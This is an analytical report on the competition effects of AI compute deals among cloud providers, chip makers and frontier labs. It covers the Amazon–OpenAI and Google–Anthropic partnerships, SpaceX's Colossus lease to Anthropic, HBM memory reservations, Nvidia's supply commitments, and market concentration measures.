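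The Frontier deal appeared to conflict with Microsoft's rights, because Azure was still the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's API at the time. OpenAI and Amazon planned a stateful service on AWS that would remember earlier work and keep track of a user's tools and data. Ordinary API calls are stateless, so the customer has to resend any earlier context with each request. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that stateless calls to OpenAI's models would still run on Azure, even when they came from a partnership with Amazon.

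But a stateful service also has to call the model. If an agent on AWS sends OpenAI's model a request at every step, the customer gets much the same thing as API access through Amazon. In March, the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action. The April 2026 amendment, which ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, removed the main cause of the dispute before any court could rule on it.

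Amazon gains from supplying both labs, since it earns cloud revenue whichever one attracts more customers. Being an early partner did not secure Anthropic all of Amazon's chips. OpenAI's 2 gigawatts of Trainium will use manufacturing capacity that Amazon might otherwise have used for Anthropic.

### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented them out through its cloud. It began delivering them to customers' sites in the second quarter of 2026, and Alphabet expects these sales to grow sharply in 2027. Meta was an early buyer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs too, Parekh reports. That week Oracle announced that it would offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027 (Hale, 2026, *'The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of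 compute'*), which would make it the first competing cloud to do so.

A lab that buys TPUs outright has less to fear from Google than a lab that rents them. Google cannot take the chips back when Gemini needs more compute, and it sees less of what the lab does with them. But Google still decides how many to sell and who gets them first. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) notes that Google keeps most of its TPUs for itself.

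Sales to Meta and OpenAI are strong evidence that Google is not using TPUs to shut out its largest competitors. But these buyers already had a great deal of compute, so the sales are much weaker evidence about whether a new lab could get TPUs in similar numbers.

### The FTC's study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying such partnerships in January 2024 by ordering companies to hand over information. Its staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, according to the FTC. The staff published their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, in January 2025. They did not consider whether any of the companies had broken the law.

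The staff described four features of the partnerships:

- **Spending commitments.** The labs had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services.
- **Exclusivity.** Some terms gave the cloud companies exclusive rights, which could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers or use several at once.
- **Control.** The cloud companies received shares and, in some cases, a share of revenue. They also gained certain rights to be consulted or to influence decisions.
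- **Information.** The cloud companies could get sensitive technical and business information about the labs that other companies could not.

The FTC staff also warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers. Tech Monitor reports that most of the staff's data ended in September 2024, and the deals have changed a lot since then. Exclusivity is now less of a concern, since Microsoft has given up its exclusive rights and both labs rent from several clouds. The spending commitments have become much larger. Amazon's planned investment in OpenAI alone is more than twice the total for all three partnerships in the FTC's study.

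Google and Amazon seem to have limited formal control over Anthropic. Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will choose a majority of the board. The contracts also limit Google to 14.99% of Anthropic and Amazon to 12%, but each can waive its own limit. Google and Amazon could still influence Anthropic through delivery dates and the conditions on their financing.

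The study has had little visible effect on policy. The FTC published it three days before President Trump took office, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered its significance under the new administration uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). In March 2025 the US Justice Department also dropped its proposal in the Google search case to force Google to sell its stake in Anthropic.

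### The British reviews

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the same three partnerships under merger law. It can review a minority investment if the investor gains material influence over the other company's policy and the deal meets a turnover or market share test.

| Partnership | Decision | Why the CMA could not review it as a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover was too low, and the companies' combined market share did not meet the test |
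| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not moved from that to control |

The CMA made these decisions without assessing whether the partnerships were good for competition. The Amazon decision depended partly on Anthropic being small in Britain, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue has since reached $17 billion a quarter. Under its guidance, the CMA may examine a shareholding of 15% or more, which could explain why Google's is limited to 14.99%.

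In July 2025 a CMA inquiry group found that competition in the British cloud market was not working well. It recommended that the CMA consider using newer powers to impose rules on Amazon and Microsoft, but not on Google, whose market share was much smaller. Such rules could make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers, but they would not require a provider to supply a lab with scarce chips.

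### Labs without a hyperscaler partner

Anthropic and OpenAI get these terms because they can promise very large orders. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI compute, including $730.4 billion from OpenAI and $671.5 billion from Anthropic. Microsoft and Meta account for another $136 billion, which leaves about $32 billion, or 2%, for all other buyers combined. The total includes maximum amounts that buyers may never spend and omits chips that companies such as Google buy for their own data centres, but the gap is far too large for those problems to explain.

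A new lab can rent TPUs or Trainium on ordinary terms, but it has no comparable investment to help pay for them. A company with $1 billion of revenue could not commit to Amazon's $110 billion minimum, and Google's revenue targets would rule out a lab that has not yet released a product. In a shortage, a new lab also competes for the capacity left after Google and Amazon meet their own needs and their commitments to Anthropic and OpenAI.

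Meta and SpaceXAI can do without a partner like Google or Amazon because their parent companies own large data centres. An independent start-up has neither such a partner nor such a parent. Oracle's plan to rent out TPUs could give it another source of computing capacity in 2027, but Oracle has also promised OpenAI about $300 billion worth of capacity.

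## SpaceX renting its data centre to Anthropic

Unlike Google and Amazon, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX had no large, long-established cloud business. It used its Colossus data centres in Memphis for SpaceXAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude. On 6 May 2026, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for most paying subscribers, so it evidently needed many of the chips to serve customers.

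### How the lease grew

Anthropic did not announce a price, but SpaceX disclosed it two weeks later in the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the three-year total at nearly $45 billion. By the time of the prospectus, the lease also covered part of the newer Colossus 2, and in June SpaceX counted about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites.

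The companies enlarged the deal several times between May and October. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares what each company told the US securities regulator.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion once all the capacity arrives, expected in December |
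| Total over the full term | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest date to give notice | After three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days, for either company | 90 days, for either company |

Anthropic may never pay most of the $120.5 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5 billion between July and September. If that is correct and both agreements ended in May 2027, Anthropic would have paid roughly $30 billion in total.

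The contract may end early. Anthropic's executives told analysts that it would not run past the middle of 2027, according to 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, but that he thought the opposite might happen (凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026)). Each company has a bargaining reason to appear willing to end the deal.

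SpaceX has since found other tenants. In June, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. Google described this as short-term capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power*). Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to SpaceX's filing (reported in Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

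Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). SpaceX also talked to Microsoft over the summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

Google's price works out to about $8,400 per GPU per month, compared with $3,800 under Anthropic's June terms. Much of that gap is probably due to the older chips in Colossus 1, but rental prices were also rising.

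### What the transfer does to the two labs

Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1's capacity at about 300,000 H100 equivalents. The table shows that capacity under Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI, with all other figures as of December 2025.

| | December 2025 | After moving Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 1.49 million H100e |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million H100e | 0.32 million H100e |
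| Anthropic's compute as a multiple of SpaceXAI's | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The rental gives Anthropic a quarter more compute and leaves SpaceXAI with half as much. The starting figures are uncertain, but the ratio of Anthropic's compute to SpaceXAI's more than doubles at both extremes of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, from 1.2 to 2.9 at one and from 3.1 to 8.0 at the other.

But SpaceXAI's compute probably never fell as low as 0.32 million H100e, because Colossus 2 was growing at the same time. The June lease included about 105,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1. If those were Nvidia Blackwell chips, at roughly 2.5 H100e each, the whole lease came to about 560,000 H100e. That would be more than 90% of what SpaceXAI had used six months earlier, so SpaceX could not have leased that much and kept training Grok without adding chips.

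By the end of September 2026, SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts running, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. How much of this is left for Grok is not public, but a rough estimate is possible:

1. OpenAI's fleet had about 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt in December 2025. At that ratio, SpaceX would end 2026 with 2.3 to 2.8 million.
2. Google's rent comes to about $3,300 a month per H100e if all its chips are Blackwells, and Anthropic's June rent to about $2,200. At prices in that range, the three tenants' payments would cover 1.4 to 1.7 million H100e.
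3. SpaceXAI would keep roughly 0.6 to 1.3 million, at least about as much as it had in December 2025.

This depends on Musk's forecast, which requires SpaceX to add at least 0.8 gigawatts in three months. Newer chips would also give more computing power per gigawatt than OpenAI's older mix did.

The table also leaves out Anthropic's other suppliers. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that Anthropic would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about twice what Musk expects SpaceX to have in total. So Anthropic would probably have pulled further ahead of SpaceXAI even if SpaceX had kept all its chips, though not by as much.

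### Why SpaceX helped a competitor

Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in 2026. He changed his mind after meeting Anthropic's staff, and said he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*).

SpaceX also had a technical reason to rent out Colossus 1. It had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A tenant that runs the site on its own, mostly to answer users' requests, can avoid much of that trouble, so the chips were more useful to Anthropic than they were to SpaceX for Grok.

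SpaceX also needed the income. Its AI business had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in a single quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, and the company was about to offer its shares to the public. Anthropic's original rent was $3.75 billion a quarter.

Refusing to rent to Anthropic would have done little for Grok by comparison. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $15 billion of compute it rented from SpaceX each year supported about $31 billion of sales. Even if Anthropic had found no other chips and lost all those sales, Grok would have had to win nearly half of them to replace the rent, and OpenAI and Google were better placed to win them.

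SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is good evidence against the prediction that suppliers will always deny compute to their rivals. Chips were scarce, and SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers if Anthropic left. It could probably have turned Anthropic away without leaving the site empty, but it went on to rent Anthropic much more capacity.

The deal is weaker evidence that a leading lab would rent chips to a rival. SpaceXAI was the smallest of the five large labs and struggled to use its data centre. A leading lab that could use all its chips itself would give up more by renting them out, and by refusing, it could expect to win more of the weakened rival's customers.

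SpaceX also kept the option to stop renting to Anthropic. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", and SpaceX can use any capacity it takes back for its own models. A supplier that rents to a rival today may be less willing to do so once its own lab needs the chips.

### What Anthropic risks

Jing worries about one lab depending on another. SpaceX could give Anthropic slower service, less capacity or a higher price at a critical moment. Anthropic might avoid upsetting SpaceX even if SpaceX made no threat.

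If Anthropic is SpaceX's unnamed customer, SpaceX received about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure between July and September. SpaceX's share of the computing was smaller because, according to Anthropic, its short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable long-term capacity.

SpaceX could give notice in January 2027 and have some of its chips back by early April. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this right begins before much of the replacement capacity is due. Google's and Amazon's new chips may fill part of the gap.

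The most direct way to reduce this risk would be to require SpaceX to give more notice than Anthropic must. With a year's warning, Anthropic could order replacements instead of rationing its customers' usage. The contract could also fix the price, require automatic refunds for poor service, and require SpaceX to cut its own computing jobs in the same proportion as Anthropic's if power ran short. Anthropic has already won some protection, since the June terms would have let either company give notice from about August 2026. Anthropic would probably have to pay more rent for further protection, because SpaceX wanted a short commitment.

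In July Musk promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). A refund clause would protect Anthropic better, because Anthropic could enforce it. Outside the contract, Anthropic's best protection may be SpaceX's dependence on the rent. Anthropic and Google's rent now makes up more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), and few other customers could pay $3.1 billion a month.

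### What SpaceX might learn

Jing worries that a compute provider can see how heavily a customer uses its chips and when the customer schedules training runs, and may learn about the customer's model designs and research priorities. The provider can learn some of this without reading any files, since a large training run draws power in a recognisable pattern.

Cloud companies that also build models usually promise to keep customers' information away from their own researchers. SpaceX would find that promise harder to keep, because Anthropic's contracts are with SpaceX.AI LLC, part of the AI business that develops Grok. A useful clause would name the few employees who may see Anthropic's usage data, bar them from working on Grok, and let an outside auditor check the access records. Anthropic could also keep its model files encrypted with keys that SpaceX does not hold, and run its most sensitive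 training elsewhere.

None of this would hide the size of the bill from SpaceX's executives, who negotiate the contract and decide how many chips Grok gets.

### Whether SpaceX still wants to compete

A company that earns billions from a rival may also try less hard to beat it. According to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026), the *New York Times* reported in November 2026 that Musk had told SpaceX's staff they were falling behind in AI and that what mattered most was how much money each chip earned. By that standard, Grok has to earn more from a chip than Anthropic or Google would pay to rent it.

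That is a normal business calculation, and it may put scarce chips where customers value them most. It could still leave the world with one fewer frontier lab. A young product rarely earns as much per chip as an established one, so a company that applies the test strictly may never give its own lab the compute to catch up.

The way Anthropic pays its rent has some effect on SpaceX's incentive to compete with it. Under the disclosed terms, Anthropic pays a flat monthly fee, so SpaceX earns nothing extra when Claude wins a customer from Grok. A share of Anthropic's revenue, like the one Microsoft takes from OpenAI, would give SpaceX a more direct reason to hold Grok back. A promise by SpaceX to limit Grok would harm competition even more, and it would be open to challenge under the Sherman Act as an agreement between competitors. Neither company has disclosed such a promise.

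SpaceX also needs to be able to get its chips back if Grok improves. A long notice period protects Anthropic but delays the chips' return to SpaceXAI. Staggered end dates would be a reasonable compromise. If a quarter of the capacity came up for renewal every six months, Anthropic would know well in advance what it might lose, and SpaceXAI could plan its next large training run around the returning chips.

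## Reserving memory and packaging capacity before chips are made

SpaceX could rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic because the chips were already installed. Most of the accelerators that labs will use in 2028 have not been built yet, but some companies have reserved the memory and factory time needed to make them.

The scarcest input limits output. Suppose that in one year the world's factories can make processors for 10 million accelerators and package 8 million, but can make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only 6 million. A company that reserves half of the HBM has claimed half of that year's accelerators, even if it has not yet ordered any processors.

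### Few suppliers at every step

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for much of the AI supply chain, mostly using 2025 market shares.

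| Input | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 92% made in Taiwan | No company-level figure |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Cloud infrastructure, for comparison | Top three companies, 63% together | 1,410 |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the market is about as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal suppliers. The figure for logic wafers is a country's share, not a company's, and is based partly on research from 2021, but TSMC makes nearly all AI processors outside China. Samsung also makes advanced processors. *OpenAI's deeper Samsung tie-up lands on a foundry* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Samsung's factories were running out of capacity in September 2026, just as OpenAI said it was producing chips with the company.

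TSMC and Nvidia do not publish how much of TSMC's packaging capacity Nvidia has reserved. Nvidia has probably reserved between half and two-thirds of it, in line with its shares of the AI chips and computing capacity shipped by late 2025.

HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator, so a rise in its price can weaken Nvidia's competitors even when they can get enough of it. Suppose memory makes up 40% of production costs and its price doubles. If designers kept their own prices the same, one with a gross margin of 75%, like Nvidia's, would see its margin fall to 65%, while one with a 50% margin would fall to 30%. Akimitsu argues that the main danger upstream is losing an input altogether, because a higher price barely changes the cost of the finished product. That is true of gallium, a metal used in tiny amounts, but not of HBM. When an input accounts for 1% of a product's cost, doubling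 its price raises that cost by only 1%.

Memory prices have become a problem for Nvidia too. It expects a gross margin of 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, down from about 75%. Its finance chief, Kress, expects a partial recovery the following year, helped by higher prices for Nvidia's products, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신*. Cloud companies and labs will then pay some of the extra cost.

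Akimitsu also considers these markets largely beyond the reach of antitrust authorities because the suppliers are abroad, but that seems too pessimistic for memory. Samsung, Hynix, Micron and other makers fixed DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002. According to the OECD, Samsung paid $300 million and Hynix $185 million in penalties in the United States, and the European Commission later fined nine companies a total of €331 million. There is no public evidence of a similar agreement today, and a shortage this severe would raise prices without one.

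### What it means to reserve memory

A chip designer that wants HBM for 2028 may begin by giving a memory maker a forecast of its needs. The forecast commits neither company, though the memory maker may use it for planning. A long-term agreement gives the designer a stronger claim on supply, usually in return for a promise to buy a minimum amount. The designer can also prepay part of the price, which helps the memory maker buy equipment and gives the designer a good reason to go through with the purchase.

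Suppliers do not always separate these commitments in describing their order books. In October 2026, Samsung said it had sold all its HBM for 2027. SK Hynix said its production through 2029 was effectively accounted for, but this included volumes still under negotiation (Jie, 2026, *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies*). SK Hynix's head of HBM sales said customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. Some of that demand may be exaggerated, since a buyer that expects to receive half its order has a reason to ask for double.

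### OpenAI's letters of intent

On 1 October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its programme of very large data centres. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two suppliers planned to increase production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". DRAM is the working memory in ordinary computers, and HBM is made of stacked DRAM chips. A wafer start is one silicon disc entering production, and each disc yields hundreds of chips.

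The 900,000 figure was a target, not an order. OpenAI announced no price, minimum purchase or end date. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* reports that the letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy memory or the suppliers to deliver it. If so, OpenAI had not secured the memory, because Samsung and SK Hynix could still sell it to someone else.

OpenAI's target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month was a large share of world production, which TrendForce's *OpenAI’s Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* implies was about 2.25 million. Samsung and SK Hynix together had about 70% of the DRAM market at the time, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Samsung, SK Hynix set to supply chips to OpenAI’s Stargate project* (2025). If their share of wafers was similar, the target equalled about 57% of their combined output. They could not have met it without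 building much new capacity or turning away many existing customers.

The deal's estimated value suggests that nobody expected such volumes soon. IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society, cites a figure of more than 100 trillion won (about $71 billion) over four years. At 900,000 wafers a month, that is only about $1,650 a wafer, which seems far too low for HBM. The estimate probably assumed a slow build-up to the target or much smaller deliveries.

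There is still no public figure for how much memory OpenAI has received under the letters. Deliveries would be hard to count anyway, because most of OpenAI's HBM arrives inside accelerators that Nvidia and others have already paid for. The same wafers could be counted in both OpenAI's target and Nvidia's orders. OpenAI needs its own HBM mainly for the chip it is developing with Broadcom.

OpenAI does not seem to have secured close to 40% of the world's DRAM. Sam Altman described a "very supply-constrained environment" on a podcast shortly before he visited Samsung and SK again at the end of October 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reports that the companies announced no new memory deal after the visit.

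### What happened to prices

Contract prices for DRAM rose sharply after OpenAI signed the letters, and in December 2025 Micron closed Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand. The Deep Dive connects both events to the letters. Even non-binding letters could have had these effects if other buyers believed that much of the supply was gone and rushed to sign their own contracts. But the timing is weak evidence that the letters were the cause, since Nvidia and other companies were also buying much more memory.

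Prices were still rising a year later. Jie reports that TrendForce forecasts a 121% increase in the average price of HBM in 2027. Part of that increase comes from a shift to HBM4, a newer and more expensive type, so the price of any one product should rise by less. Kress expects supply bottlenecks, including memory, to last at least until Nvidia's 2028 financial year ends in January 2028. Even the largest buyers are paying more, and TechRadar attributes part of Microsoft's growing investment spending to memory and storage costs.

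### Nvidia's commitments

Nvidia reports its reservations to shareholders every quarter, so they are much better documented than OpenAI's. The October 2025 figure below comes from Kress's commentary, which Boardroom Alpha reproduced, and the October 2026 figure comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue that quarter | Commitments as a multiple of revenue |
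|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $81.6 billion | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

Nvidia's supply commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, while its quarterly revenue doubled. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion in the latest quarter, so the $390 billion of commitments would cover more than three years of production at the same pace. Nvidia will probably use the supplies sooner because it expects to keep growing. In August it forecast revenue growth of about 70% in its next financial year, and in November it raised that forecast (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). As of July, about 96% of the commitments were due before the end of January 2029.

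Nvidia says in its July filing that its supply commitments are mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. The memory contracts are with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026), so Nvidia has a claim on output from all three HBM makers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts the new memory commitments at up to $160 billion, which equals the rise in Nvidia's total supply commitments between April and July. Most but not all of that rise was for memory, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

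Nvidia's commitments are firmer than OpenAI's letters, but in some cases Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or change an agreement before it places a firm order. It may have to pay extra to do so. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the $390 billion falls under such agreements.

How a memory reservation affects frontier labs depends on who holds it. Nvidia sells to competing labs, so the memory it reserves can still reach any of them. Its reservations threaten other chip designers most, including AMD, Google, Amazon and start-ups. A lab such as Anthropic could suffer indirectly if Google and Amazon could not get enough HBM for the TPUs and Trainium chips it uses. A lab that reserved memory for its own use would take it from competing labs more directly, so OpenAI's letters would have been a bigger threat if they had been binding.

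The OECD suggests that competition authorities may need to focus on companies' shares of future orders rather than data from recent years. For memory, this could reveal a problem years before any chips are delivered. But authorities would have to separate firm orders from targets. An authority that counted targets as orders would have concluded in October 2025 that OpenAI controlled 40% of the memory market.

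### New factories or other buyers' memory

A large reservation does not necessarily leave less for everyone else. It may persuade a supplier to build a factory, or it may simply move the buyer to the front of the queue. The change in the amount left for other buyers is

*N* + *U* − (*R* − *B*).

Here *R* is the amount a company reserves, and *B* is the amount it would have bought without a reservation. *N* is new output that exists only because of the contract, and *U* is any reserved supply the company passes on to others. Suppose a chip designer would have bought 30 units of HBM but reserves 45.

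| Situation | New output (*N*) | Passed on (*U*) | Change for other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new factory, and the designer keeps everything | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| No new factory, but the designer resells 10 units | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| A factory financed by the contract has opened | 25 | 0 | +10 |

The same contract can reduce the memory available to newcomers in 2027 and increase it in 2029, because a memory factory takes years to build. Samsung's HBM is sold out for 2027, so a newcomer will benefit little that year from any factory that today's contracts finance. A lab that cannot get chips for two years may not survive long enough to use the extra supply.

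New construction is only partial evidence that a reservation helped, because memory makers with rising prices and full order books have reasons to expand anyway. Board papers or loan agreements showing that a supplier would not have built the factory without the contract would be stronger evidence. Total DRAM output also matters, because moving an existing production line from ordinary DRAM to HBM gives AI companies more memory but leaves less for makers of phones and computers. Micron's exit from the consumer business looks more like this kind of shift than an increase in supply.

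Resale would show whether buyers are reserving more than they need, but there are no public records of Nvidia or OpenAI passing unused memory to another company. Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional* describes OpenAI's deals as covering uncut wafers, which a supplier could still turn into several kinds of memory. If OpenAI were storing such wafers while other designers could not get enough memory, that would be strong evidence of hoarding, although American law makes over-buying very hard to challenge. Nvidia's inventory is easier to track. In October 2025 it was $19.8 billion, about four months of sales at cost. A much larger stock of unused memory would be a warning sign, but Nvidia might also be waiting for packaging or preparing to launch a new chip.

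Average prices would rise in the short run in either case, so it would be more useful to compare what Nvidia and a small chip designer pay for the same HBM and how long each waits. Large buyers normally get discounts, so what matters is whether the gap grows after a big reservation. Prices for later delivery would also help. If a small designer could sign a contract for 2029 at well below the 2027 price, that would suggest suppliers expect new factories to ease the shortage. If it could not get a 2029 contract at any price, the large buyers' reservations would be shutting it out for much longer than it takes to build a factory.

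## What the deals have in common and whom they shut out

Most of the published contracts promise one buyer a large amount of future capacity, and often one company also gets shares in the other. No published contract stops a supplier from selling compute to a particular rival lab. The most at risk are therefore companies that need chips later and rival suppliers that lose a large customer.

| Deal | Whom it binds | Length and exit | Supply covered | Equity link | Whom it might shut out | Evidence of exclusion |
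|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI exclusivity | OpenAI | 2019 to January 2025; no exit disclosed | All of OpenAI's compute | Microsoft owns part of OpenAI | Rival clouds; OpenAI, if Microsoft built too little | OpenAI's products ran short in 2024 |
| Nvidia–OpenAI campus in Ohio | Both | 20-year lease; exit not disclosed | One site, 4.25 gigawatts at first | Nvidia owns part of OpenAI | Rival chip designers | None yet; opens in 2028 |
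| Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership | Small clouds | Six years for one partner | First two partners: about 3% of the 2025 world total | Nvidia shares revenue | Large tenants | Reported limits on tenants |
| AMD–OpenAI warrant | Both, for the first gigawatt | To October 2030; further purchases optional | First gigawatt: about a third of AMD's 2027 plans | OpenAI can earn AMD shares | Later buyers | Two rival labs got their own deals |
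| Google–Anthropic | Both | To 2033; exit for an unfixed material breach | Up to 1 million TPUs, then several gigawatts | Google owns part of Anthropic | Later TPU buyers | None for large labs; Meta and OpenAI also buy TPUs |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Both | To 2036; exit for an unfixed material breach | Up to 5 gigawatts | Amazon owns part of Anthropic | Later Trainium users | None for OpenAI, which signed later |
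| SpaceX–Anthropic | Both | To 2029; 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Colossus 1: about 2% of the 2025 world total | None disclosed | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI gave up chips but added others |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | Nvidia and its suppliers | Mostly to January 2029; some can change | Over three years of current production | None disclosed | Other chip designers | Scarce memory, but no known refusal |
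| OpenAI's memory letters | Reportedly nobody | No end date | A target of 40% of world DRAM | None disclosed | Other memory buyers | No sign that OpenAI got the memory |

The evidence in the last column is probably incomplete. Suppliers keep their delivery records private, and a start-up that never got enough chips to train a large model would leave little public evidence.

### How much compute the leading labs hold

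The five largest labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating, assuming that chips take three months to install. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were operating, and the five labs had 51%. OpenAI's share was 11% on the first assumption and 15% on the second. Clouds also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that compute would add up to five percentage points.

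Treating the five labs as a market of their own gives an HHI of about 2,220. That is above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, but even five labs with equal fleets would score 2,000. If Colossus 1 moves from SpaceXAI to Anthropic and nothing else changes, the index rises to about 2,360.

Under their 2023 guidelines, US antitrust agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market. The lease raises it by 140 points, but SpaceX can take the chips back and has been adding others. Treating the five labs as the whole market is also artificial. Measured against all 16 million H100-equivalents, their shares contribute only about 325 points to the index. Customers spread their use of frontier models across a dozen providers, and Akimitsu calculates an index of about 1,150 for that usage.

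### Why uncommitted supply is a better measure

A new lab can only rent chips that are not already in use or reserved, and one contract can take a large share of those while covering little of the world's total. Suppose the world's compute grows from 16 million to 48 million H100-equivalents in a year, and buyers have already reserved 28 million of the 32 million new units. A lab that then reserves another 2 million takes half of the remaining new units but only about 4% of the world's compute.

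| What the reservation is compared with | Amount (million H100e) | Share taken by the new contract |
|---|---|---|
| All compute at the end of the year | 48 | 4% |
| Compute added during the year | 32 | 6% |
| Added compute that nobody had reserved | 4 | 50% |

The installed stock also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs between July and September 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more compute than OpenAI's whole fleet had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's order for up to one million TPUs equals about 14% of the compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025, if all of them are TPUv7s. At its recent rate, Broadcom would ship that many TPUs in less than four months.

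Nobody publishes a figure for uncommitted supply, but two sources suggest that it is small. In AIStockWire's tally, buyers other than OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta hold about 2% of signed contracts by value. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold.

This measure can also overstate the harm. Reserved chips sometimes return to the market, as SpaceX's did, and a contract that pays for a new data centre may not take capacity from anyone else. The measure works best for the next year or two, before new factories can open. Because no single reservation uses up the supply, a competition authority would also need to add the large buyers' contracts together, as the Supreme Court did with the petrol companies' contracts in *Standard Stations*.

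### From 20% to 80% in five years

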